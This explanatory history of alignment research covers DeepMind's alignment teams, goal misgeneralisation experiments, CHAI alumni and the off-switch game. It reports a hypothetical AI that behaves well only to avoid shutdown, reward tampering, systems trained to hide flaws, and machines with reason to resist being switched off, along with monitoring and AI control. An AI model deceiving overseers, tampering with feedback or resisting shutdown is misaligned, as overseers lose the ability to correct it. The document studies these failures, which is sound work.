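Writing summaries for Shah may have taught Ngo something about explaining alignment research. But his revisions to the syllabus suggest that he used Shah's work when he thought it was the best available and replaced it when he found something better. In a follow-up curriculum for people who had finished the first course, Ngo warned them not to assume that researchers agreed on the value of any line of work, and advised them to form their own opinions.

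### Dan Hendrycks and machine learning researchers

Hendrycks, the other early contributor, wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with three other researchers to make the case for safety to a different audience, the wider machine learning community. He summarised the paper himself in one issue of the Alignment Newsletter, so readers did not get the outside opinion that Shah considered one of the newsletter's most valuable features. But the issue did bring the paper's list of problems to people who already followed Shah.

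He had also started the ML Safety Newsletter, which was on Filan's list in 2022. Professionals were as likely to recommend it to each other as to recommend Shah's; both averaged 3.0. People solving alignment problems rated the two about equally useful.

Hendrycks then spent eight months on a course called Introduction to ML Safety. According to *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course*, no existing course introduced students to safety research based on experiments with machine learning, and none had the lectures and assignments a university would expect. Most existing material also assumed that readers were unusually open to the idea of existential risk from AI. This limited how much Shah's newsletter could improve the field's reputation, because he wanted to impress AI researchers outside the safety community but relied on intuitions that many of them did not share.

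Hendrycks and Blair's *ML Safety Newsletter* has outlasted Shah's newsletter, but it comes out much less often. By mid-2026, it had reached 18 issues in about five years, while Shah had published 173 in a little over four. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* recommends the *ML Safety Newsletter* for "highly technical safety news".

### What replaced it

Other people soon tried to fill the gap left by the Alignment Newsletter. In October 2022, three months after its last issue, *Newsletter for Alignment Research* announced a weekly series called the ML Safety Updates. Its producers had been making short videos about new research for seven weeks, and now also offered them as a podcast and an email. They argued that the existing newsletters either favoured particular topics or had not kept up to date over the past year.

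The closest thing to the newsletter database is now a yearly review. The first, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, appeared in 2023. Its compilers complained that most existing maps of alignment research were too old to be useful, and that nobody had an overview of what everyone was doing or which projects had been abandoned.

The third review, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), is much larger than anything Shah attempted. Its compilers processed every arXiv paper on alignment, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter, and organised about 800 links by line of research. For many of these they give the work's rationale, its funders, some of the people doing it and the main criticisms. They also follow ideas that did not work out. They aim partly to help new researchers find their way around, and LessWrong's *AI Alignment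 Intro Materials* lists the review among its introductory posts.

The compilers admit they specialize in almost none of this work and spent only about two hours on each entry. Shah covered far less, but had usually thought about a paper long enough to explain why its results held and say whether he believed them. A newcomer can use the review to learn which lines of research exist and who objects to them, but will have to look elsewhere for that kind of explanation.

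Newcomers usually start with a course or a student group. In October 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism was directing people to Ngo's curriculum, along with a version for groups that prefer to read during meetings. HAIST, a student group at Harvard, says on its page *Many Other Resources* that the same curriculum inspired its introductory programme. Further down the page, it lists Shah's and Hendrycks's newsletters as extra reading.

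MAIA, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran an eight-week reading group in the summer of 2026. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) starts with machine learning and forecasts of AI progress, then covers badly specified rewards and systems that learn the wrong goals. Ngo's course had almost the same name and covered much of this material in a similar order. Students do all the work in weekly meetings, with help from experienced teaching assistants. Shah had hoped the newsletter would let people manage without a mentor, but groups like this one provide something close to one.

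A website Miles founded still recommends his videos in *Browse our introductory content*, alongside the 80,000 Hours podcast. The podcast had the highest total usefulness in Filan's survey.

DeepMind now teaches newcomers directly through *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team*, 75 minutes of recorded talks and exercises on the alignment problems the team expects and its current approach to them. *Self-study*, a 2026 directory of courses, includes it. DeepMind's researchers also publish updates on their own work. Arb Research lists a 2025 update in which the team reported negative results for a method of interpreting neural networks and gave the method a lower priority.

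Readers of this material know whose view they are getting, which was less obvious when a DeepMind employee wrote a newsletter about the whole field. But someone with only 75 minutes will hear about alignment from a single company. The yearly review helps correct this by listing outside criticisms of DeepMind's safety work next to the work itself.

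## DeepMind's Alignment Team in 2022

In May 2022, during the newsletter's five-month break, DeepMind advertised jobs on its Alignment Team and its Scalable Alignment Team. Both were part of its Technical AGI Safety group, which Shah had joined about a year and a half earlier. The advertisement listed some of the teams' research and described how they worked and what applicants could expect. It was unusually detailed for a job advertisement, but it probably showed the teams at their best because it was meant to attract applicants.

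### Two teams

Roughly speaking, the Alignment Team came up with approaches to alignment, and the Scalable Alignment Team tried to make the most promising ones work on the largest models. The Alignment Team ran many small projects at once. It relied mainly on argument to judge whether a technique might work on much more capable systems, which was fast but gave researchers less chance to find out they were wrong. The Scalable Alignment Team ran a few large projects, mostly on language models.

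The teams also focused on different failures. The Alignment Team worried about an AI system knowingly acting against its designers' wishes, while the Scalable Alignment Team worried about cases where people cannot easily tell what they want or whether they have got it, for instance because nobody notices a subtle error in an answer.

The Scalable Alignment Team planned to have AI systems criticise their own answers and each other's. In a debate, for example, two systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Such criticism would help people supervise systems that know more than they do, but a system could still mislead the judge if it made up its explanation after reaching the answer on other grounds. The team therefore wanted explanations to match the system's real reasoning. A full record of that reasoning might be too long for anyone to read, so people would still need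 help reviewing it. Researchers would also search for rare failures that ordinary use does not reveal.

### Freedom with a condition

Researchers on the Alignment Team had a lot of freedom by DeepMind's standards. To start a project, they had to find enough colleagues to work on it and persuade their manager that it would reduce existential risk about as well as anything else they could do with their time.

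Every new project also needed a "theory of change", an explanation of how it would reduce existential risk. The rule was meant to keep people from working on interesting conceptual questions that never connected to that risk. It could not guarantee that an explanation was right, and a clever researcher could probably come up with one for almost any project.

The team encouraged members to talk to colleagues who saw alignment very differently and try to reach agreement, or at least understand each other. Members could make this a research project.

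Seven current projects give an idea of what people chose. Three were mainly conceptual:

- studying the dangers of judging advanced AI only by its results, when people can no longer follow how it gets them;
- examining arguments about how hard alignment is;
- comparing ways of dividing the alignment problem into parts.

The other four were mainly experimental:

- demonstrating failures of inner alignment;
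- explaining "grokking", in which a neural network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples;
- building tools to interpret large language models;
- testing feedback on a system's reasoning process instead of only its answers.

None of them was about assistance games or inferring people's preferences from their behaviour, the subjects Shah had trained in at CHAI.

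### Eight earlier works

The Alignment Team also listed eight earlier works that its members had led. Victoria Krakovna, whose doctorate in statistics was from Harvard, appears to have led or co-led five:

- a collection of examples of specification gaming;
- research on avoiding side effects, which included the relative reachability method that Shah compared with his own at Berkeley;
- an entry in a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a system to report what it knows even when people cannot check;
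- a study of agency in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules;
- an explanation of specification problems using Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

Ramana Kumar worked with her on the last three. He had a doctorate from Cambridge, where he studied how to prove that software is correct.

Tom Everitt, who came from the Australian National University, led the work on agent incentives. His method uses diagrams of a system's decisions, their effects and its reward to work out what the system has a reason to influence. Jonathan Uesato, who had worked on the robustness of neural networks at DeepMind, led a project on tampering, where a system that learns from people's approval might learn to interfere with how they give it. In his method, people rate an action chosen independently of the one the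 system takes, so the system gets no credit for corrupting the rating.

These seven works owed little to CHAI. The eighth, on learning objectives from feedback about hypothetical behaviour, had a closer connection with Berkeley.

### Feedback on things that have not happened

The idea appeared in December 2019, about a year before Shah moved, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019). The goal was for a system to learn which actions are dangerous without first taking them. Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine were at Berkeley, but Reddy did the work as an intern at DeepMind, where his other co-authors, Shane Legg and Jan Leike, worked.

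Their method is called ReQueST, and it works as follows:

1. **Learn the environment.** The system learns to predict what happens in its environment, using data from random behaviour.
2. **Invent behaviour.** It uses these predictions to construct hypothetical sequences of events. It looks for sequences whose reward it is unsure about, sequences it expects to be very good or very bad, and sequences unlike those it has already asked about.
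3. **Ask the user.** The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the system updates its model of the reward.
4. **Act.** When the user is satisfied with the model, the system uses it to plan in the real environment.

In the second step, the system looks for a sequence τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful a label would be, p is how probable the sequence is according to the learned environment, and λ controls the balance. If λ is too low, the system may ask about scenes that make no sense. If it is too high, it asks only about ordinary ones.

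The paper illustrates this with the trolley problem. Suppose the user has only labelled cases where a train can switch to an empty track, or where switching would kill more people than staying on course. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible and someone who refuses to cause a death by switching would label these cases the same way. ReQueST would generate a case in which switching kills one person and staying kills several, because the user's label would show which view they hold.

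In a simple navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. The methods it was compared with recognised none, and their agents failed 75% of the time. However, these experiments used programs in place of human users.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, January 2022) tested ReQueST with real people in a 3D world where an agent had to eat apples without falling off a cliff. It replaced the three labels with "reward sketches", curves that people drew to show how well the agent was doing from moment to moment. This is probably the work that the Alignment Team listed, since the team credited its current members, and Reddy had only been an intern and Leike had left for OpenAI. In either case, the idea goes back to the 2019 collaboration.

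Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the world so that the system could learn to predict it, and drawing the sketches took another ten hours. The agent ate two of the three apples on average. Training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training with a standard method, and most of the falls were the contractors' mistakes.

The experiment also showed how hard it is to avoid hand-written objectives. The contractors based their sketches on how close the agent was to an apple, so the agent could score best by standing beside one and never eating it. Rahtz and colleagues fixed this with a hand-written bonus for eating.

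ReQueST is the clearest example of a Berkeley connection in the eight works, and it did not depend on Shah. An internship brought the Berkeley and DeepMind researchers together. The idea was also partly DeepMind's, since ReQueST carried out the laboratory's 2018 plan for reward modelling.

### Goal misgeneralisation

The project on inner alignment led to a better-known paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system trained with correct feedback keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

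In specification gaming, as with the vacuum robot, the feedback itself is wrong, whereas goal misgeneralisation happens when correct feedback fits several goals equally well and the system learns the wrong one.

Shah and colleagues give a small example that does not need a neural network. An assistant learns to book Alice's flights from her past choices. It scores each flight by weighting its cost, its number of stops and whether it is at night. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The assistant learns the weights 1, −5 and 2, so it scores flights as if she liked expensive flights and flying at night.

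| Flight | Cost | Stops | At night | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choice: the one Alice took | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Past choice: first alternative | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice: second alternative | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| New choice: day flight | 4 | 0 | No | −4 | 4 |
| New choice: night flight | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |

The first three rows come from the paper, and the last two are an added illustration. Both sets of weights are consistent with Alice taking the first flight, because she cares so much about avoiding stops. When neither flight has a stop, the two sets lead to different choices, and the assistant books the expensive night flight.

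Shah knew this ambiguity from inverse reinforcement learning at Berkeley. The new point is that a similar ambiguity can arise inside a trained system even when its designers have given it the correct reward.

Shah and his co-authors' general definition requires that, in the new situation, the system can do what its designers intended, fails to do it, and behaves in a way that fits some other goal. They count a system as able to do a task if a little extra training or a better prompt would get it to do so. They call this part of the definition provisional, and "a little" is open to interpretation. The system does not have to represent the goal internally or want anything.

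### Who found it first

Other researchers identified the failure before DeepMind's team did. Evan Hubinger, Scott Garrabrant of MIRI and others described the danger of learned goals in 2019, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it in experiments. Most of its authors were at Cambridge, Tübingen or Edinburgh, though one, Laurent Orseau, was at DeepMind. The group first called the problem "objective robustness failure" and later adopted the DeepMind team's term.

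Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It still played skillfully, but it had learned to go right instead of to find the coin. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made this much less common.

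In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had given it no way to tell whether the colour or the shape mattered.

Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and also made the coin invisible. The agent scored almost the same, which suggests that it had hit the coin only by accident. Langosco and colleagues had found that their agent reached the coin somewhat more often than chance, so that agent may have learned a little about the coin.

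The DeepMind paper's contribution was the name, a definition that applies beyond reinforcement learning, and examples from more kinds of system.

### An agent that follows the wrong guide

One example came from an agent that other DeepMind researchers had built to learn by watching others. This example is more convincing than most because nobody designed the agent to fail.

The agent has to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional landscape, in an order that changes each time. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, it often has an expert partner that visits the spheres in the right order. The agent learns to follow the expert and remember the order, and after training it usually succeeds on its first attempt.

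The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and kept losing reward, doing far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could see the rewards it had received, so it had enough information to detect the problem. It could still find its way around obstacles, but it had learned to follow its partner rather than to visit the spheres in the right order.

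For comparison, they also turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This failure of ability lowered its score much less than pursuing the wrong goal did. A capable system pursuing the wrong goal can do more harm than one that has stopped working.

### An agent that collects too many shields

The researchers designed another example to show how the length of training can matter. An agent on a grid gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster hits it. The agent can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then collect apples once the monsters are gone.

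One agent trained in 25-step games, in which there were almost always monsters left. When the researchers let it play for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and missed apples it could have had. An agent trained in 200-step games collected more apples and fewer shields.

The failure was partial, since the first agent did collect some apples. It also had enough information from training to work out that shields were useless by themselves, because it had never earned a point for one. But always preferring shields worked well in short games, so training did little to correct this preference. Agents trained on 100-step games saw what happened after the monsters were gone, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step games.

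### Less certain examples

In a third example, an agent learned to cut down trees so efficiently that it destroyed almost the whole forest. Trees grew back faster when there were more of them, so the agent then earned almost nothing for a long time before learning to leave some standing. If the researchers stopped trees from growing back once they were all gone, the agent never recovered.

They also gave DeepMind's language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown numbers, in which the computer asked for the unknowns before giving the answer. Gopher correctly handled problems with one or three unknowns, but when there were none it asked questions such as "What's 6?" It seems a stretch to say that Gopher had a goal here, although its behaviour meets the paper's definition. One could equally say that it had copied a habit from the examples.

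The last example is doubtful for another reason. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but the model gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery shop. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and then done the same with harmful ones. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first during training. If they rewarded answers like this one, the feedback was wrong and the behaviour was not goal misgeneralisation. Shah and his co-authors could not tell which explanation was right. The distinction is clear in a gridworld, but drawing it for a commercial language model requires knowing which answers the raters rewarded.

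### The danger and some remedies

Shah and his co-authors were mainly worried about more capable systems. One such system might do what its designers want, while another has a different goal but knows they will shut it down if it misbehaves. Both would behave well in training, so correct feedback could not tell them apart. The paper's examples do not show how likely the second system is, because most were designed to produce the failure. The authors asked for research on how often the failure happens in practice.

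Their most direct remedy was more varied training, which had worked for CoinRun and the shields, but it is hard to know what to vary. For instance, designers training an assistant before 2020 to arrange someone's social life would not have thought to include a pandemic, so the assistant might learn that she likes restaurants when she really wants to meet wherever she prefers.

Another suggestion, closer to CHAI's ideas, was that a system could keep every goal that fits its training and ask a person when those goals disagree. Alice's assistant, for example, could keep both sets of weights and ask her about the night flight. The paper compares this with work on uncertain rewards, including the original assistance game paper. It also notes that a system might ask too often if all its possible goals had to agree, while averaging them would make the result depend on how likely the system initially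 thought each goal was. The DeepMind team's work therefore included the idea of a machine that is unsure of its objective, but as one possible remedy among several, and without the rest of the assistance game.

### What later studies found

The term has since spread well beyond the two groups that introduced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin experiment to explain how AI systems can acquire unintended goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that a wrong specification and goal misgeneralisation can occur together, because a system may fail to learn even the flawed goal its designers gave it.

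*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) also helps explain why the failure happens. It studies a mouse that should find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of a thousand, and the highest possible score is 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. If training stops once the mouse is within 0.01 of the best average score, it can end with the mouse still using this strategy.

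They proposed judging the mouse by its regret, the difference between its score and the best possible score in the same maze. A second program looks for mazes with the highest regret and trains the mouse on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the program keeps moving the cheese away from the corner.

In theory, a mouse whose worst regret is close to the minimum cannot do badly in any maze the method covers. In experiments, existing versions of the method produced more robust agents than ordinary training but did not always prevent the failure. The method also requires a simulator that can produce the revealing cases and a reward that is correct in them. It helps when such cases are rare, but not when the simulator cannot represent them at all, as with the pandemic.

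In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether one can predict which goal an agent will learn. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one object and then another, and tested them with pairs of objects they had not seen together. The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. In about 90% of new pairs, a simple ranking of the objects correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even when they were no longer useful.

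These agents generally responded more to shape than to colour, whereas the agent in the earlier maze experiment had preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Such results may depend on details of the agent or the task. Brown and Young also built a model that predicted the agents' preferences fairly well from their training history, a step towards the understanding that the DeepMind paper had called for. So far they have tested it only in mazes.

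Some newer results with language models are stranger. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a model that stopped answering a set of questions correctly after training on the same questions with a different label. Other researchers have found that training a model on a narrow task, such as giving harmful advice, can make it behave badly in general. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) treats this effect as another form of unintended generalisation, but it is less closely related to the 2022 examples because the training data may itself be harmful. These studies show that language models can generalise in unexpected ways, but not how often a model with correct feedback will learn a dangerous goal.

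### What applicants needed

The teams were hiring research scientists, who usually proposed and led projects, and research engineers, who built and ran experiments but could also lead. Engineers did not need a doctorate. Neither did research scientists with comparable research skills, although the teams expected few such candidates. One rough test for a research engineer was whether they could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours.

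The Scalable Alignment Team also wanted cognitive scientists to design experiments on how people judge AI systems. These scientists needed a research record in their own field but did not need machine learning experience.

Applicants had to understand why people worry about advanced AI and be able to reason about systems that did not exist yet. An interviewer might ask an underspecified question with no correct answer to see how they dealt with a confusing problem. Applicants did not need to have read hundreds of papers and blog posts about alignment, or to have their own plan for solving it. This suggests that the newsletter was useful preparation for joining its author's team, but not a requirement.

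Shah answered applicants' questions online. He said even researchers on conceptual projects would need some practical knowledge of machine learning and would have a coding interview. His reason was that he did not trust conceptual reasoning from people with very little idea of how AI systems work. A candidate with excellent reasoning skills might still get a job after a poor coding interview.

Everyone on the team had to work in London at least part of the time, which for researchers in Berkeley meant moving to another continent. Shah admitted that DeepMind lost talented people because of this requirement, but he thought working together in person had benefits and did not feel strongly enough to ask for an exception to company policy.

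### How different the members were

The Alignment Team said its members had such different research plans and views that one would not normally expect them to work together. They were united by a desire to reduce existential risk from alignment failures.

Researchers with different backgrounds worked together on the team. The goal misgeneralisation paper had seven authors, including Shah, from CHAI; Krakovna, a statistician; and Kumar, who had worked on software verification. Kumar, Vikrant Varma and Zachary Kenton had also worked on the apple experiment earlier that year.

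The team's research was less varied than its members' backgrounds. Most of the eight earlier works dealt with flawed objectives or the behavior they might cause, and Krakovna and Kumar worked together on several. The current projects covered a wider range, so the team's research may have been broadening in 2022.

The team was much more selective about people's aims. The application form asked candidates to explain their interest in alignment. Shah said he needed to filter out uninterested candidates before the interviews, and without this question he found it hard to tell them from candidates who were interested but had not bothered to say so. Once hired, people had to justify each new project by its effect on existential risk.

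This allowed plenty of disagreement about how hard alignment is and what to do about it, but less about whether the risk deserved so much attention. Someone who doubted that it did might have had useful criticisms of the team's work, but would probably not have applied and would have struggled to write a theory of change.

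## Anca Dragan, Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and other later arrivals

Anca Dragan, one of Shah's supervisors at Berkeley, followed him to DeepMind about three years later. In *Optimized Misalignment*, a short talk on 9 December, Dragan (2023) announced that she was taking leave to become director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Two of her former students, Hadfield-Menell and Fisac, were in the audience.

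Dragan had been a professor for eight years and had come to alignment through robotics. She said it was time for her to work on alignment in industry as well, because AI systems were becoming more capable. Her new job covered current generative AI, the systems that would follow it, and near-term to long-term risks. Her remit is wider than that of Shah's team, which concentrates on existential risk.

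Dragan also said she would stay in the San Francisco Bay Area and build up a group there. Researchers at Berkeley could now join her without having to work in London, which the Alignment Team had required in 2022.

In an undated statement from her time as an associate professor, the Future of Life Institute's *Anca Dragan*, Dragan was "highly skeptical" that one could extrapolate from current progress to "general AI" anytime soon. She cared about safety anyway, because designers had no good way to prevent side effects, which could be catastrophic for society even with narrow AI tools. In the 2023 talk she mentioned growing capabilities but gave no dates, so it is unclear whether she had changed her mind.

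Dragan probably still holds the post. The research non-profit FAR.AI still listed her as director on its profile page, *Anca Dragan*, in July 2026, though the page is undated and may not be current.

### The problem she was still working on

Dragan spent the rest of her talk on a weakness in reward learning. A system that learns from people needs a "human model", a rule that connects people's actions to what they want. As with Shah's robot and Alice, researchers usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake. Dragan called this assumption useful but "completely wrong".

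If someone picks one of two answers 73% of the time, the usual formula implies that she values it one unit more than the other. But if she picked it so often because it came first on the screen, the system will learn the wrong reward, and more data of the same kind will only increase its confidence in that reward.

Dragan reported that even a very small error in the wrong place in the human model can make the learned reward catastrophically wrong. She and her colleagues had also found that a better human model guarantees a better reward model if people's behaviour is "log-concave" in the reward. This roughly means that the logarithm of the probability of what they do never curves upwards as the reward parameters change. She thought that real behaviour probably violates this condition, but only slightly.

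Dragan said she had tried for years to model people and had made little progress. She now hoped that large models could help, because they seemed to capture human behaviour better than her formulas did. That would be a reason to want access to such models, although she did not give it as a reason for moving.

She also traced reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used technique, back to Berkeley. In 2015 and 2016, researchers there asked people which of two behaviours was better and learned a reward function from the answers, an approach that she said "later became known as" RLHF. But other groups had also worked on learning from comparisons, and DeepMind had its own plan for reward modelling by 2018, before Dragan moved there.

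### Emmons and Jenner

Scott Emmons and Erik Jenner were doctoral students of Russell's at CHAI. In 2024 they co-wrote a paper with Dragan and Russell on what happens when people give feedback without seeing everything the AI sees. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) summarises the paper as showing that training on such feedback can teach a system to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws. The two students and Dragan, the new director, therefore already knew each other's research.

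Jenner joined the AGI Safety and Alignment Team as a research scientist in February 2025, according to his profile on the website of MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers. At CHAI he had tried to make monitors fail that check a model's internals for signs of bad behaviour. At DeepMind he has worked on monitoring a model's written reasoning and on AI control, which aims to keep a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. He has also supervised more than a dozen people through MATS, CHAI internships and other programmes, so he has kept some connection with newcomers at Berkeley.

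Emmons helped found FAR.AI before he joined DeepMind. The date he joined is less clear. He listed CHAI as his affiliation on the November 2024 paper with Garber, but he may already have moved by then, since Shah still listed Berkeley months after his own move.

There is better evidence that Emmons has left. In December 2025, MATS's *Scott Emmons* described him as independent and "most recently" a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Foresight Institute's *Scott Emmons* still lists him as working there, but that profile is undated and probably older. If he joined after November 2024, he stayed about a year at most.

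Emmons's work also changed direction. At CHAI, he had studied assistance games, attacks on AI systems and the inner workings of a chess-playing network. His later profile does not mention assistance games and emphasises monitoring a model's written reasoning, which he considers a substantial defence when a system has to reason in order to misbehave.

### Other arrivals from Berkeley

Michael Dennis reached DeepMind before Dragan did. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) listed him among four CHAI students who had finished their doctorates in the previous year and taken up or accepted new positions. Russell gave DeepMind as his destination but did not name a team, so the report does not establish that Dennis joined DeepMind's safety work. In 2020, Dennis had written a paper with Shah, Dragan, Russell and others arguing that assistance games are better than learning a reward separately and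 then acting on it.

Alex Turner wrote his doctoral thesis at Oregon State University on how to stop AI systems from seeking power, and then held a postdoctoral position at CHAI, according to Shapira in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. By May 2026 he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

| Person | Tie to Berkeley | Arrival at DeepMind | Role | Latest known position |
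|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Dennis | Doctorate at CHAI | Position accepted or begun by May 2023 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anca Dragan | Professor and CHAI co-investigator | Announced December 2023 | Director, AI safety and alignment | Probably still director |
| Scott Emmons | Doctorate at CHAI | Unknown, probably late 2024 or 2025 | Research scientist | Left by December 2025 |
| Erik Jenner | Doctoral student at CHAI | February 2025 | Research scientist, AGI Safety and Alignment Team | Still on the team, according to his profile |
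| Alex Turner | Postdoc at CHAI | Unknown, before May 2026 | Research scientist | Resigned by mid-July 2026 |

The table omits David Lindner and Neel Nanda. Lindner developed Deep RLSP with Shah while at CHAI, but he was affiliated with ETH Zurich. The terms of his stay at CHAI and the date of his move to DeepMind are unconfirmed. Nanda works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, and any tie he has to Berkeley is also unconfirmed.

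Turner left DeepMind in protest against a contract that lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models for any lawful government purpose. He objected that the contract had no binding restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Fortune (2026) quoted him in May as saying he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. Turner (2026) wrote in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that the restrictions were even weaker than OpenAI's and that he could not stay "in good conscience".

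Shah's reason for working at a company was that someone who understands the research should be there when the company makes its decisions. Turner was there, but he failed to stop a military contract. His failure shows that being present is not enough, but it is weaker evidence of how Google treats technical advice. Shah hoped to advise on alignment methods, and DeepMind has a commercial reason to listen to that advice.

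### Where other CHAI alumni went

DeepMind was one of several places that hired people from CHAI. In 2020, the centre announced the destinations of three people, including Shah. A 2021 CHAI notice listed new roles for five people, including Hadfield-Menell, who was also in the 2020 announcement. Russell's 2023 report adds four more, for a total of eleven people.

| Destination | Number | People |
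|---|---|---|
| Universities | 6 | Fisac (Princeton), Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Karthika Mohan (Oregon State), Andrea Bajcsy (Carnegie Mellon), Paria Rashidinejad (postdoc at Berkeley), Steven Wang (master's student at ETH Zurich) |
| DeepMind | 2 | Shah, Dennis |
| Other companies or parts of Google | 2 | Thanard Kurutach (Cruise, a self-driving car company), Cody Wild (Google Research) |
| Non-profits | 1 | Adam Gleave (FAR.AI) |

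More than half of the eleven went to universities, and fewer than one in five went to DeepMind. Mohan, Wang and Wild had been staff or postdocs at CHAI. The other eight were finishing doctorates, and four of them went to universities, two to DeepMind, one to another company and one to a non-profit. The group is so small that one different decision would change DeepMind's share of the eleven by nine percentage points.

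Emmons, Jenner and Turner are in the earlier table because they went to DeepMind. Adding them to the DeepMind row without counting the colleagues who left CHAI at the same time and went elsewhere would exaggerate the flow to DeepMind. The three announcements cover only 2020, 2021 and the year to spring 2023. They rarely include interns, who may also have had a tie to Berkeley, and they record only where people went next, not any later moves.

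Judging Berkeley's importance to DeepMind would require knowing not only these names but also how many people DeepMind's safety teams hired from elsewhere. Berkeley's influence may be greater than the number of people who moved suggests, because two of them, Shah and Dragan, became leaders.

### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is a good example of what people learned at CHAI. Dragan helped invent it, and Emmons later helped show where it fails. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine has reason to let people turn it off. A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to resist, even without a built-in instinct for self-preservation, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off.

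The game, which Shah covered in issue 69 of his newsletter, is a small assistance game between a person and a robot. The robot is considering an action that would be worth U to the person. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and can wait for her decision, switch itself off, or act at once and bypass her, for instance by disabling its off switch. Both players receive the same payoff.

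| Robot's choice | Person presses the switch | Person lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

If she always chooses correctly, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)] to the robot, where E means expected value. Without waiting, the best it can do is max(E[U], 0). The first quantity is never smaller than the second, and it is strictly larger if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

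This is because her decision carries information. If she presses the switch, the action must have been bad for her, and the robot's only objective is to do what is good for her. If she pressed it at random, her decision would carry no information, and the robot could always do at least as well by making the decision itself.

The philosopher Sven Neth extended a numerical example from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, and his paper *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) works through both versions. In Russell's example, a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth the average, 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will agree, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

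In Neth's version, Rob is 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel. The last column of this table is an added calculation of the highest error rate at which Rob should still ask her, if he sometimes mishears yes as no or no as yes.

| Possible value to Alice | Book at once | Ask first | Gain from asking | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |

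Confident Rob still has a weak reason to ask. He should book without asking if he mishears more than about one answer in eighty, or if the question takes more than half a unit of Alice's time. The original result assumes that asking takes none of her time.

### When the robot should not wait

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew that the person might make mistakes. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school with no adult aboard. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch, because the child is far worse than the car at deciding what to do.

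To study such cases, they assumed that the person lets the robot go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. At β close to zero she almost always chooses correctly, and at very large β she chooses almost at random. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

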